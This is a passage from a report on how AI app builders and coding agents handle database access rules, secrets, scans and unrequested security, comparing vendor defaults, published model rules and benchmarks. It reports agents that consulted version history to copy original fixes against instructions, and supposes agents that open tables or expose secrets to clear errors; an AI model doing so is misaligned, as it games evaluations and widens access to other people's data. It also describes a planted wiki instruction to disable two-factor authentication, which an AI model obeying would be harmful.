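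A warning helps only a user who can act on it. A developer who learns that row-level security is off can write the missing rule or explain why the app doesn't need one. The volunteer may not understand the message, or may be afraid that a fix will break the page the night before a run. A warning that described the consequence in plain English and offered to make the fix would be more useful, but it would be close to a question, and the table would still stay open if the volunteer ignored it.

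## The case for putting protection in the platform, and the defaults vendors have chosen

Both approaches so far work only if the assistant adds the right check, or the volunteer gives the right answer, for every app. A third approach puts the protection in the database, the web framework or the hosting service, which can refuse an unsafe setting no matter who wrote the code. Koul (2026), of the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues in *The VibeSec Reckoning* that telling an AI to "be secure" is not enough, because agents take the easiest path and often recommend insecure configurations. Koul wants people who build apps with AI to start from templates and tools that are secure by default. In an article about v0, the app builder from the hosting company Vercel, VentureBeat similarly argued that a written policy doesn't help if the tools can't enforce it.

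### Mistakes that the user can see

One argument for putting protection in the platform is reliability. Suppose an assistant turns on row-level security for 98% of the tables it creates, and its lapses are independent. An app with 20 tables then has about a one-in-three chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of having at least one table without it. A database that keeps every new table closed by default avoids this risk until someone starts opening tables.

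A closed default also makes the assistant's mistakes easier to notice. This is probably the best reason to rely on the platform, because the volunteer can tell whether the page works but not whether it is safe. If the database starts open and the assistant fails to protect the members' table, the page still works and the volunteer posts the link. If the database starts closed and the assistant fails to grant access, the page shows an error that somebody has to deal with.

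Although the platform has no more information than the assistant about who should see the medical notes, it can reject settings that would be wrong for almost any app, and it can block access to a table until someone decides who should have access.

### New tables that start closed

Sharma writes in *Building Fast, Staying Secure* that Bill Harmer, Supabase's head of security, prefers to control access at the data itself rather than add more layers around it. For years, though, Supabase's defaults left much of that work to the customer. In a standard project, every new table came with grants that let signed-out and signed-in visitors read, add, change and delete rows. Only row-level security restricted this access, and someone had to turn it on.

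Supabase tightened its defaults in stages during 2026. Its *Breaking Change* (2026), published in February, announced that an app's older public key would no longer retrieve a full description of the database's tables and columns. The change took effect for new projects in March and was due to extend to all projects in April.

The larger change was to the grants. On 28 April, Supabase (2026) let people create projects in which the page cannot reach a new table until someone grants access. This began to become the default for new projects on 30 May and was scheduled to take effect for existing projects on 30 October. Tables that already existed keep their old grants. According to a Supabase guide, a project's default depends on when it was created and how its owner has set it up.

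Postgres blocks access without a grant however a table was created, so the new default covers tables that a coding agent creates with database commands. Row-level security is still on by default only for tables created in the dashboard. In a January review of its security work, Supabase (2026) described a one-click option that turns it on for every new table, whatever tool created it, but the owner has to choose that option. Otherwise, the page cannot access a table that an agent creates in a new project, but the table has no row rules, and those rules become essential as soon as the agent grants access. Supabase therefore tells developers to treat the grant, the row-level security switch and the policies as one unit.

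The company also e-mails owners about any table without row-level security and sends a weekly summary of other misconfigurations. These alerts may help a volunteer who has a Supabase account and reads its e-mails, but they don't restrict access to the table.

### Secrets that stay on the server

A platform can store secrets where only server functions, such as the one that sends the club's e-mails, can read them. Lovable recommends this. If a user pastes a key into the chat, Lovable detects it and helps the user store it on the server instead of in the code.

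Even when the key is hidden, a stranger can send messages in the club's name if the server function accepts requests from anyone. The function also needs to check who is calling and what they may send.

Web frameworks can also separate browser code from server code. In Next.js, a framework from Vercel, private settings stay on the server unless their names begin with NEXT_PUBLIC_, in which case Next.js copies their values into the page. Vercel tells v0 users never to give a sensitive token that prefix. The default is safe, but if a page fails because it can't read a key, an agent could add the prefix to make the page work.

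If a secret leaks, the company that issued it can sometimes limit the damage. When one of Supabase's newer secret keys appears in a public GitHub repository, Supabase automatically cancels the key and notifies the owner. This helps only when the leak is somewhere the company can look.

### Private projects and public websites

An app builder has to control access to both the project, which holds the source code and the user's chats with the assistant, and the published website. Replit's *Project Visibility* describes projects that are visible only to invited people and, if the project belongs to a shared workspace, the workspace's other members. The user can then publish a version that anyone with the address can open. Lovable also keeps the two settings separate, so a private project can have a public website.

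On Lovable, a newly published website is public unless the user or a workspace administrator has chosen otherwise. Customers on the Free and Pro plans can restrict a site to people they invite, but they can invite at most ten people per project, and the running club has forty members. Opening the site to a whole workspace requires a Business or Enterprise plan, so the volunteer will most likely leave the page public and depend on the login and row rules inside the app.

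Lovable lets people with edit access create preview links to an unfinished version of a website. Anyone with the link can open that version without an account, even if the published site is private. On the Free and Pro plans, these links expire after seven days.

Base44, another app builder, advises customers to start with the most restrictive visibility that lets the app work. The advice is sound, but it protects only the people who follow it.

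### Scans and blocked deployments

A scan looks for known problems and reports them, but someone has to act on the report. Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, notes that scanning is optional in many vibe coding tools. Replit is an exception, as it automatically reviews the files its agent changes for common insecure patterns and exposed secrets, then runs another scan before publication. Base44 users have to start the scan themselves.

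A host can go further and refuse to publish an app that fails. Vercel's *When code is written by AI, secure defaults must be the foundation*, from August 2025, reported that v0 had blocked more than 100,000 insecure deployments since launch. The company called each one "a security incident that never happened", which is too strong because some of those apps presumably had no private data or no visitors. Still, the figure shows that a host can refuse unsafe deployments on a large scale.

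Lovable gives users more ways to publish an app despite critical security findings. When a user opens the publishing window, Lovable spends about ten seconds checking the database's access rules, the outside software packages the app uses, and any tools it offers to other AI assistants. If there are critical findings and the app uses Lovable's built-in database, a second window offers to fix them or publish anyway. If the user asks the assistant in the chat to publish, Lovable publishes the app and reports how many critical findings remain. The workspace's owner can turn on a setting that blocks publication until someone resolves the critical findings. The setting is available on every plan but is off by default, except in new Enterprise workspaces.

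The checks are free, but repairs may not be. Lovable gives each account ten free fixes, and each becomes available again 24 hours after use. Even a free fix requires the workspace to have at least one credit, the unit in which Lovable charges for work. A volunteer who runs out of credits the night before a run can publish an app with a critical finding but can't ask Lovable to repair it. Only Enterprise customers can schedule scans. Simulated attacks through a partner company, Aikido, cost extra.

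### The defaults side by side

The vendors' defaults differ most in what happens if the user does nothing.

| Vendor | On without any action | Left to the user | How someone can override it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase | New projects keep new tables out of the page's reach; row-level security on tables created in the dashboard; e-mail alerts | Row-level security on tables created any other way; every policy | Grant access, turn row-level security off, or write a policy that admits everyone | New-table default from 30 May 2026; dashboard default in place by January 2026 |
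| Lovable | Projects private to the workspace; quick checks before publication | A private website; the full code check; automatic fixes; blocking on critical findings | Choose "publish anyway" or ignore the finding | Project privacy from November 2025; quick checks from June 2026; other settings undated |
| Replit | Projects private to invited people and workspace members; checks on the agent's changes and before publication | Reviewing findings and sending them to the agent to fix | Dismiss a finding, or turn off the setting that blocks critical ones | Undated documentation |
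| Vercel v0 | Blocking of some insecure deployments | Replacing keys regularly; for companies, rules on who can open an app | Give a secret the prefix that copies it into the page | Blocking reported in August 2025; other guidance undated |
| Base44 | Encryption and protection of the platform itself | Reviewing visibility and permissions; running a scan | Acknowledge a finding, which hides it from later scans | Undated documentation |

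Base44 tells customers they do not need to be security experts to build a safe app. It also tells them they are responsible for the app's security settings and should always review its permissions before publishing. A beginner may find this hard without some of the expertise that Base44 says is unnecessary.

### How Lovable's defaults changed

A 2025 security disclosure, CVE-2025-48757, drew attention to Lovable apps with missing or inadequate row rules. It covered 170 apps, according to Bytewise's *6 Supabase RLS Misconfigs in 90% of Vibe-Coded Apps* (2026). Lovable has since changed when it scans an app and what it looks for.

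Until June 2026, Lovable's standard check before publication took several minutes. The company then replaced it with an automatic scan of 10 to 15 seconds, which looked for missing row policies and other database mistakes but did not analyse the app's own code for flaws in its logic (Lovable, 2026). Lovable's security documentation describes an automatic check that flags tables with no row policies and tables with a policy that lets everyone in. A check for only the first problem would pass an app whose policy let anybody read every row.

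Lovable changed its project visibility settings on a different timetable. Before 6 November 2025, projects on free plans were public by default, and only paying customers could change that. From that date, Lovable made new projects private to their workspace on every plan and let all customers change the visibility of existing ones. In December, it changed the default for workspaces that had been set to public.

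Older public projects remained, and in April 2026 they were the subject of a dispute over outsiders' access to users' chats. The Stack (2026) reported that Lovable had accidentally restored access to chats on public projects in February, while reorganising its permissions. A researcher said the company's fix had covered only new projects. On 22 April, Lovable ended public projects and made all existing ones private to their workspaces.

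A safer default for new projects can leave existing ones exposed for months, as Lovable's did. Supabase's new grants have the same limitation, since existing tables keep their old grants. Converting everything at once would protect existing projects sooner, but it could break working apps that rely on the old setting.

The February mistake also shows a risk of central control. A single change by the vendor exposed chats in many projects, though their owners had done nothing. A mistake in the platform can affect all of its customers, while an assistant that omits a row rule usually harms one app. But the vendor can also fix a platform mistake for everyone, which is much harder when thousands of apps each contain their own version of it.

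### Rules that are on and still let people in

A table can have row-level security turned on and still be open, because a policy may give everyone access. That mistake is fairly easy to detect, but Supabase warns about several others that are harder to spot by reading the policies.

One involves views, which are saved queries that an app can read as if they were tables. Suppose the organiser asks for a summary of runners by distance, and the assistant creates a view that draws on the members' table. By default, the view runs with the permissions of the powerful account that created it, so the row rules don't apply. If the view includes the medical notes, anyone with access to the view can read all of them, even though the rules on the original table are correct. In recent versions of Postgres, one extra setting makes the row rules apply to the view.

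A policy can also rely on information that users can edit. The club's policy might admit anyone whose account is labelled "organiser". Supabase keeps two sets of labels for each account, and users can edit one of them. If the policy checks that set, a member could make themselves an organiser. The policy would still look specific and sensible, and work correctly for everyone who used the page as intended.

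Functions stored in the database need separate attention because, according to Supabase, row-level security doesn't apply to them and every role can call a new function by default. Turning off automatic exposure for new tables doesn't change this. A function that runs with its creator's permissions could return rows that the policies would have withheld.

Supabase recommends a set of tests for every table, saying in its guide that until they pass, developers "don't know whether the policies do what you intended". The tests try to read, add, change and delete rows as the owner of a row, then as another member, then as a visitor who isn't signed in. Postgres may refuse an edit without producing an error, because it finds no rows that the person may change. A test that only checks for an error would then give the wrong result, so Supabase's examples also check that the original row is intact.

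Such tests catch a rule that doesn't do what its author meant, but they are less useful if the author meant the wrong thing. If an assistant wrongly assumes that all members may read the medical notes, it can write a policy that lets them and a test that confirms that they can.

A person could at least test the result. In April 2026, Supabase's *Changelog* announced a tool that lets an owner read data in the role of any visitor and see which policies apply. It was a preview that owners had to turn on, and it covered only reading. The volunteer could use it to find out what a stranger sees, but only if someone had told them to check.

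### What the scans miss

Which flaws Lovable finds in the club's app depends on the kind of scan. Before publication, the automatic checks should flag the members' table if it has no row rules or has a rule that lets everyone in. They don't cover the mail key in the page's code or the unchecked text in the medical-note box. Finding those requires the advanced checks, which read all of the app's code and normally run only when somebody starts them. Lovable estimated in its documentation that this longer scan usually takes 3 to 13 minutes.

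The blocking setting has the same gap. It counts critical findings from every kind of check, but Lovable uses the latest results even if they are out of date and does not require a new run of the advanced checks. An app could therefore pass with the mail key still in its page if nobody had scanned the code since the assistant put it there. Lovable warns that passing the block does not prove an app is secure, and advises customers to test their access rules.

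Some access rules are safe in one app and dangerous in another. "Any signed-in member may read every row" suits a table of running routes but not a table of medical notes. A scanner can reasonably guess that a column named "medical_note" is sensitive, and an AI that reads the whole app may do better, but neither can tell whether a running club wants all its run leaders to see the notes.

Automatic repairs have the same problem. Base44's *What a security scan checks for* describes a button that applies recommended rules to data everyone can see. One possible rule lets only a record's creator view or edit it. This would protect the runners' notes from strangers, but it would also hide them from the organiser, who needs them before the run. Base44 saves a copy of the app before each fix, so the volunteer can undo the change, but that would let everyone see the notes again.

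### Opening a table to clear an error

A closed default protects the app only while it stays closed, and anyone who sees an error message is under pressure to open it. Supabase tries to make that step easy. If the page requests a table without a grant, the error names the missing permission and includes the command to add it. Supabase says this lets an agent correct itself instead of producing a broken request.

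The suggested command grants access to whichever role made the request. If the volunteer tries the club's page before signing in, the request comes from a signed-out visitor, so the command gives signed-out visitors permission to read the table. They still see nothing if row-level security is on and no policy gives them access. But if the agent created the table with a database command and never turned on row-level security, the suggested command gets the page working and also lets signed-out visitors read the whole list.

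Supabase also publishes instructions for customers whose apps break after they adopt the new default. The instructions restore the automatic grants for future tables, then restore access to all existing tables at once. The customer then has to revoke access to each private table individually. Row-level security still applies, but an agent trying to restore the app quickly may stop before revoking that access.

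The company replies that an explicit grant is at least a deliberate step that appears in the code, where a reviewer can find it. This helps a professional team much more than it helps the volunteer, who will never read the code. For people like the volunteer, a vendor could let an agent restrict access to a table freely but require it to ask a person before opening access, in words such as "This will let anyone read your members' medical notes." Lovable already asks for approval before publishing from the chat, unless the user has turned this off.

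Users can loosen the scans as well. Lovable lets them ignore a finding if they give a reason, and one of the options is "I accept this risk." Ignored findings no longer block publication. Since June 2026, the scanner and the coding agent have also shared a record of what the user dismissed. Lovable reported that in its tests this feature reduced ignored findings by about 20% and made scans more accurate. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone whether the scanner raised fewer false alarms or stopped reporting real problems that users would previously have dismissed.

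### What a stricter default costs beginners

App-building platforms sell speed to people who may never have made software before, so every refusal makes the product less attractive. Lovable acknowledged this when it shortened its security scan, writing that many builders lack the expertise or patience for security and that the new version would no longer delay them for minutes at publication. It promised the same protection for the most common issues and kept the slower code review as an option.

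Changes to a database can confuse customers too. Supabase gave owners of existing projects six months' notice of its new default for tables, with several e-mails and a tool that flagged affected tables. In a support thread about the notice, one customer was still unsure whether the change affected their project. A club volunteer would probably have found the e-mail at least as puzzling, because it was mostly database commands.

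These choices show that vendors expect friction to hurt their business, but not how many beginners would leave if an app builder refused to publish an app with an open table. That number probably depends on how the builder handles the refusal. A message about a missing row-level security policy wouldn't help the volunteer decide what to do next, whereas asking who should see the medical notes and then fixing the problem for free might take less than a minute.

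Lovable recommends that every workspace block publication when there are critical findings, but it turns this setting on by default only for new Enterprise workspaces. Those customers are the most likely to have someone who can judge whether a finding matters. Sticklight, a smaller app builder, flags critical issues but always lets the user publish anyway. Both policies avoid blocking beginners by default, but they leave the final decision to people who may not understand the warning.

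## What published rules for assistants say about scope and security

The three views disagree first about whether the volunteer's request for a sign-up page included a request for a safe one. If it did, an assistant that leaves the members' table open has done only part of the job; otherwise, adding a login goes beyond what was asked. AI companies have published rules on how their models should interpret requests, some in general documents about behaviour and others in the system prompts of coding products.

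OpenAI's general document is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. The company wrote that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A user who requests an app without mentioning security creates such a situation.

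The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec arranges its guidance under five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimization includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the people affected and following professional norms. Both are reasons to protect the runners' medical notes, because a leak is foreseeable and a competent web developer would not leave the notes open to the public. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach and also wants models to strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. These values are general, so applying them to the club's page is an inference.

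Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The October 2025 version is therefore still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, although some of its wording may have changed. Mowshowitz also thought that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates between the two versions, mostly about teenage users and false premises.

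### What the user left out

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to look past the literal wording of an instruction to the intent behind it. They should consider the plausible unstated goals of everyone with a stake in the request, including third parties, and assume that a user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. Neither a reasonable organiser nor the runners would want strangers reading members' medical notes, so these passages support the view that a request for the page includes a request to make it safe. The passages mention code only in the case of a user who pastes in a program and its failing tests without any instruction, and presumably wants a fix.

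The same version warned models not to pursue goals "in ways that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user describes a quarrel with a colleague, for example, the assistant can suggest how to approach the colleague but must not send a message itself.

OpenAI distinguished actions that a request makes logically necessary from actions that it doesn't clearly imply. The assistant should take the necessary actions and tell the user about them, but ask before taking the others. This was a guideline, the weakest of OpenAI's levels of rule, so context could override it without an explicit instruction.

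The distinction works well for booking a trip but less well for security. A login still works even if the app stores passwords as plain text, and a members' list still works even if anyone on the internet can read it. Almost no protection is logically necessary if the request is only for a page that works, but a lot is necessary if a running club must be able to use the page safely. People can apply the test only after deciding what the request includes, which is the point in dispute.

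It does help with one part of the club's request. The volunteer asked for a page where the organiser can see the list, which suggests that other visitors should not see it. The app can't do that without recognising the organiser, so the request implies a login for at least one person, though not clearly for the forty members who fill in the form.

### Examples that involve code

One of the 2025 examples is closer to the dispute. A function is meant to find the smallest number in a list, but it starts with zero as the answer, so it gives the wrong result when all the numbers are positive. Someone asks the assistant only to add type annotations, which are labels for the kinds of data the code handles. In a chat, the assistant should add the labels and point out the bug without fixing it. If a developer's program will use the output directly and the developer has asked for only code, the assistant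 should leave the bug in and not mention it.

The same reasoning would apply to a security problem, though the example doesn't involve one. If the volunteer asked for a new button colour and the assistant noticed that the table was open, it should report the problem and leave the fix to the volunteer. A rule that the assistant not mention such problems makes sense when a professional has built it into a larger system and needs output in an exact format. It would be a poor rule for an app builder, where the volunteer may have no other chance to learn about the open table.

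The reasoning is weaker for a new app. In existing code, the person who wrote the faulty function may have had a reason for it, and an unexpected change could break something else. When an assistant writes the club's page from scratch, there is no earlier decision to respect, and the assistant itself created any open table.

OpenAI specified that code a model writes itself should normally run without syntax errors. This was part of a broader rule against mistakes that would make a response less useful or harm whatever somebody does with it next. An open table could count as such a mistake, but the passage included no security standard. In another example, a user asked for a web form that sends a name and a comment to a server, much like the club's form. OpenAI used the example only to show whether the assistant should put explanatory text around the code.

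The document did include a case in which a model should recognise bad security. A user asks an assistant to follow the security updates on a company's internal wiki, but the page contains instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The assistant should stop and ask for confirmation, because the instructions contradict ordinary security practice. OpenAI evidently expects its models to know what weakens a system. But the model in that case was given a suspicious instruction, and an assistant that leaves the club's table open has no such instruction to notice.

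### Side effects and permissions

In September 2025, after releasing an agent that could take actions for users, OpenAI added rules on the scope and side effects of an agent's actions, according to its release notes. Users and developers cannot override these rules. Under them, an agent should keep to a scope that it and the user both understand. If an action outside that scope seems to be in the user's best interest, the agent should ask for approval first.

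This supports the people who want assistants to build only what the user asked for, at least when an assistant is changing an existing app. But OpenAI also allowed a product's design to set the scope, and gave the example of a coding assistant with understood limits on what it may change. An app builder could tell its customers that it protects every database it creates, and row rules would then be within the agreed scope even if a customer never mentioned them.

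The rules on side effects favour caution about widening access. OpenAI lists "expanding permissions to systems or data" as a side effect, along with deleting files and sending e-mails. Under these rules, agents should keep side effects to a minimum, prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and avoid disrupting people who aren't users. If the club's list comes up empty and the agent fixes this by letting everyone read the table, it has expanded permissions on other people's data, and the volunteer can't undo any leak that results.

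The same preference for reversible steps supports starting with the table closed. Under OpenAI's rules, an agent that is unsure of a user's goals should minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause, and an unwanted restriction is easy to remove. But OpenAI wrote these passages about actions an agent takes, such as booking flights, and its examples don't include an insecure setting in a finished app. The passages therefore apply less directly to the first design of the club's database than to an agent that later loosens the database's restrictions.

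### Unstated standards in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It describes helpfulness as balancing several considerations, including "interpreting instructions neither too literally nor too liberally" and attending to a person's underlying goals and unstated standards. Safe storage of medical notes is a plausible unstated standard for a club. A login for members falls somewhere between leaving the table open, which would be too literal a reading of the request, and making every runner set up two-factor authentication, which would probably be too liberal.

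Anthropic also wants Claude to ask what a conscientious professional would do in its position. Its examples of professional standards include doing careful work even if nobody will check it, which closely fits the volunteer's situation, as well as staying within the scope of the request and raising concerns about a decision while respecting the other person's right to make it. A professional web developer would feel the same tension, and most would hash the passwords without mentioning it but ask the client before adding a sign-in screen to a public page.

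The published rules address harm to third parties more explicitly. Anthropic does not want Claude to harm them on a user's behalf. It asks Claude to hold uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than requested behaviour, and direct harm to a higher standard than harm that occurs through another person's free choice. Nobody told the assistant to leave the members' table open, which makes the omission harder to excuse, but the harm is less direct because a stranger has to choose to read the notes before anyone suffers.

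If the volunteer explicitly asks for a public list, the case for refusing gets weaker. But the runners still have not consented, and Anthropic counts consent among the things Claude should weigh. None of these passages is specifically about database rules or logins, so a reader has to infer how they apply to code.

### What vendors tell their coding products

System prompts contain more specific instructions. OpenAI publishes the source code of its Codex command-line agent, including the system prompt. Under a 2025 version, the agent may be ambitious when a user starts something new, but in an existing project it should do "exactly what the user asks with surgical precision" and leave unrelated bugs alone, although it may mention them. These instructions are about scope and don't mention security. They would give Codex more freedom to add protection on the volunteer's first request than on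 a request the following week to change the button colour.

The prompt in the open-source version of Bolt, an app builder from StackBlitz, instead tells the model to turn on row-level security for every new table and to write policies based on who has signed in. The model therefore doesn't have to work out whether a request for a sign-up page implies a protected table. The instruction also makes some kind of login likely, since the policies can't identify the organiser without a sign-in. StackBlitz's hosted service may use a different prompt.

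In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a file in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code that let anyone recover the source code, including the prompts. The prompts in that version included instructions not to introduce flaws such as SQL injection, cross-site scripting or others in the OWASP Top 10, and to fix insecure code the model noticed it had written. They also included instructions not to add features beyond the request, or validation for situations that cannot happen.

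These instructions conflict less than they appear to. The prompt called for checks where data enters the system, such as on user input, so it gave the model no reason to skip checking the medical-note box. The OWASP list ranks broken access control first, so leaving the members' table open arguably violates the ban on common flaws. But a login for members could count as either part of access control or an unrequested feature, and the prompt did not specify which.

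The version of the prompt for Anthropic's own employees described the model as a collaborator and included an instruction to point out any bugs it noticed next to the code it was working on. For larger changes, and any change to an app's server side, a second agent had to try to break the result before the first could report that it had finished. The customer version had neither instruction, and directed the model to try the simplest approach first and not overdo it. At least under those prompts, professional engineers had more help finding unnoticed flaws than a volunteer with no engineering experience did.

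### The club's page under these rules

Together, the rules support hashing the club's passwords, keeping the mail key on the server, and displaying medical notes as plain text. These steps follow professional norms and take no meaningful choice away from the volunteer, so the assistant needn't ask about them and can just tell the volunteer in a sentence what it did. The rules also give it good reason not to open the table to strangers just to clear an error.

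The rules don't settle whether members should need a login to fill in the form. A form that anyone with the link can submit is normal for a club that wants new runners, and it is safe enough if submitting an entry doesn't let a visitor read anyone else's. A login would let members correct their own entries later, but some would have to reset a forgotten password first. The rules also don't settle whether a deputy should see the notes.

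Under OpenAI's guidance on questions, the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and where it can, start work while it waits for the answer. For the club, it could build the form, give only the organiser access to the list, and ask who else needs to read the medical notes. On trivial matters, such as whether phone numbers need a country code, it can state its assumption in the reply so the volunteer can correct it.

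The hardest case is a volunteer who hears the warning and decides to make the list public anyway. OpenAI compared a good assistant to a conscientious employee, who may object politely but respects the user's final decision. That works when only the user bears the risk. In the same document, OpenAI asked models to consider third parties when interpreting an instruction, but it did not explain how to do so when the instruction is already clear. Its privacy rule doesn't settle the case either, because it mainly covers requests for private information about people, and the volunteer is asking for software that would expose such information later.

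### From written rules to finished apps

A published rule describes how a vendor wants its product to behave, but the product may not follow it. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec usually describes behaviour the company expects to reach within about three months. Its released models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and training can't cover every situation. A model can also behave well in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

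OpenAI also justified its detailed rules by saying that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation, how somebody will use its output, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. This reason applies directly to security. It supports developers who complain about unneeded checks. It also supports a vendor such as StackBlitz that decides in advance whether checks are needed, because the company knows that its customers' databases will be on the internet.

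OpenAI has started to measure how closely its models follow the Model Spec, using test scenarios presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The company reported broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though a small part of the gain came from judging older models by recent rules. It groups the scores by section of the spec, so a better score for staying within scope, for example, doesn't show whether a model protects a database nobody mentioned. The tests also cover many rules with few examples, and the 2025 Model Spec had no specific rule about unrequested security for them to check.

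The Model Spec also describes the model alone, while the volunteer uses a product with its own system prompt, tools and settings. These can matter a great deal, as Qu and colleagues found when they ran the same Claude model in different coding agents. Lovable changed its prompt after Wiz found exposed secrets, but we can't tell from that change alone how many later apps kept their secrets on the server.

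To measure the effect of a written rule, a researcher would have to give the same model the same request with and without the rule, then test the finished apps for missing protection and unwanted additions. If a prompt contains instructions to avoid vulnerabilities and to add nothing extra, the researcher can't tell from reading it which instruction the model will follow when the volunteer asks for a sign-up page.

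## What assistants build when the prompt says nothing about security

To see whether an assistant adds safeguards nobody mentioned, a researcher can ask it for features and then check the finished app for missing protections. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, ran the test closest to the volunteer's situation. In April 2026, they had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, build the same web app for managing jobs and uploading files.

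### Six requests for features

The agents received six requests, one after another, covering sign-up and login, file uploads, search, administrator pages, messages from an outside service, and settings for putting the app online. Each agent built the app three times with FastAPI, a Python web framework, and three times with Next.js, for 12 sessions in total. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 scripted tests on each result. Of these, 25 checked requirements from the requests, such as blocking ordinary users from administrator pages, and the other eight checked for protection that no request had mentioned.

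| Protection that nobody requested | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping file requests from reaching outside the intended folder (path traversal prevention) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Not revealing which e-mail addresses have accounts | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Handling a negative page number in a search | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Rejecting a very weak password | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Limiting repeated failed logins | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
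| Three security headers, which tell browsers to apply extra restrictions (three tests) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Claude Code passed 41.7% of these tests and Codex passed 39.6%. The protections that always appeared are part of making a requested download, login or search handle odd input properly, while those that never appeared are separate additions, such as a counter for failed logins. Ong and Vikati concluded that both products mostly built only what the prompts described. People who want an assistant to write the requested parts well and add nothing else might be fairly happy with this, but it leaves these apps open to strangers guessing passwords without limit.

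The agents also did well on password storage. In all 12 sessions, they chose a slow hash function suitable for passwords, although no request mentioned hashing. The older assistants that Morkonda and colleagues tested often chose a fast hash function even when the task asked for hashing. The change is encouraging, though the two studies used different tasks.

The framework affected the results more than the choice of agent did. On the stated requirements, the agents scored 92–96% with FastAPI and averaged 73–75% with Next.js, where individual sessions ranged from 56% to 92%. Ong and Vikati trace about half of the gap to six tests of behavior that FastAPI's standard components provided. With Next.js, the agents had to write more of the checks themselves. In two of its three Next.js sessions, Claude Code wrote code that accepted an uploaded program file, although the request allowed only two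 kinds of data file.

This supports the case for putting protection in the platform, but two frameworks and three repetitions are a small sample. All six Next.js apps also failed a functional check, so broken features may explain some of their low scores.

A larger limitation for the running club is that the study's first request included a login and a requirement that users see only their own jobs. The results therefore don't show whether either agent would have added a login, or restricted access to the members' table, for a volunteer who asked only for a form and a list.

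### Whole server programs under attack

Research on unprompted security began before coding agents existed, with *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). Pearce and colleagues assessed code from GitHub Copilot for 18 types of flaw in single files, but did not measure whether the code worked.

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BAXBENCH*, measured both things on complete server programs. They specified 28 small applications, including a forum, a shopping cart and a calculator, and asked for each one in 14 web frameworks, which gave 392 tasks. Each task goes through these steps:

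1. The model receives a precise description of what the program should do and the name of a framework. In the basic version, the request does not mention security.
2. The model writes the whole server program.
3. The researchers run the program in an isolated environment and apply functional tests.
4. They try attacks that security experts wrote for that application, and search its files and database for problems such as badly stored passwords.
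5. The program counts as working if it passes every functional test, and as working and secure if every attack also fails.

A web calculator shows how a model can satisfy a request and still create a serious flaw. The easiest way to work out a sum a visitor types is to run the text as code. This gives the right answer to every sum, but it also lets the visitor run other code on the server. A safe version has to check the text first.

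Vero and colleagues tested 11 models, the newest from early 2025. OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, at 62%, but only 31% of its programs were both working and secure. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best combined score, 37%. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. The real share with flaws could be higher, because a program that survives these attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

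The secure programs were about 5% longer than the insecure ones on average. The difference was 15% for the calculator, and with one Python framework, Django, the secure versions were shorter. Writing a requested feature securely therefore adds little code to maintain. These figures don't include the code needed to add whole features, such as a login, because each program had to provide only the functions in its description.

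### Features that programmers once got wrong

BaxBench programs start from nothing, whereas much real work consists of adding to software that already exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from the history of 100 open-source Python projects. They made each task as follows:

1. They found a past change in which the project's programmers had fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it.
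2. They went back to the version just before the fix and used an AI agent to delete the feature that contained the flaw.
3. Another AI agent wrote a request for the missing feature, under instructions not to mention security.
4. The researchers checked that the old, vulnerable code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and that the repaired code passed both.
5. The coding agent under test then had to rebuild the feature, without seeing the security tests.

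Five software engineers reviewed the security tests so that an agent would not fail merely for solving the problem differently from the original programmers. The final benchmark has 186 tasks and covers 79 CWE types. The average solution changes 175 lines in a project of more than 200,000.

Of 12 pairings of agent and model, SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, in 57% of tasks. Its code was both working and secure in 11.8% of tasks. Across all 12 pairings, that share ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. The newest model tested was Gemini 3 Pro.

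In one case, an agent had to rebuild the part of a web library that remembers who has signed in. It recorded when each session began and how long it should last, but never checked whether that time had passed, so old sessions remained valid indefinitely. A user would probably not notice, because staying signed in is convenient.

SusVibes scores aren't a suitable estimate of how often ordinary AI-written code is unsafe, for two reasons. First, although the feature requests didn't mention security, Zhao and colleagues added a reminder to every run to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". The benchmark therefore doesn't show what the agents would have done without it. Second, they chose every task because human programmers had once got it wrong, so the tasks are probably harder to do safely than a typical feature.

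### A league table and its correction

Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, uses SusVibes to compare commercial products. Low scores help it sell its software, but it publishes its methods in unusual detail, including its mistakes. When the comparison began in April 2026, *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reported that some agents looked up the original fix in a project's version history, despite instructions not to. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 163 of 200 tasks. Endor Labs stopped giving credit for those answers.

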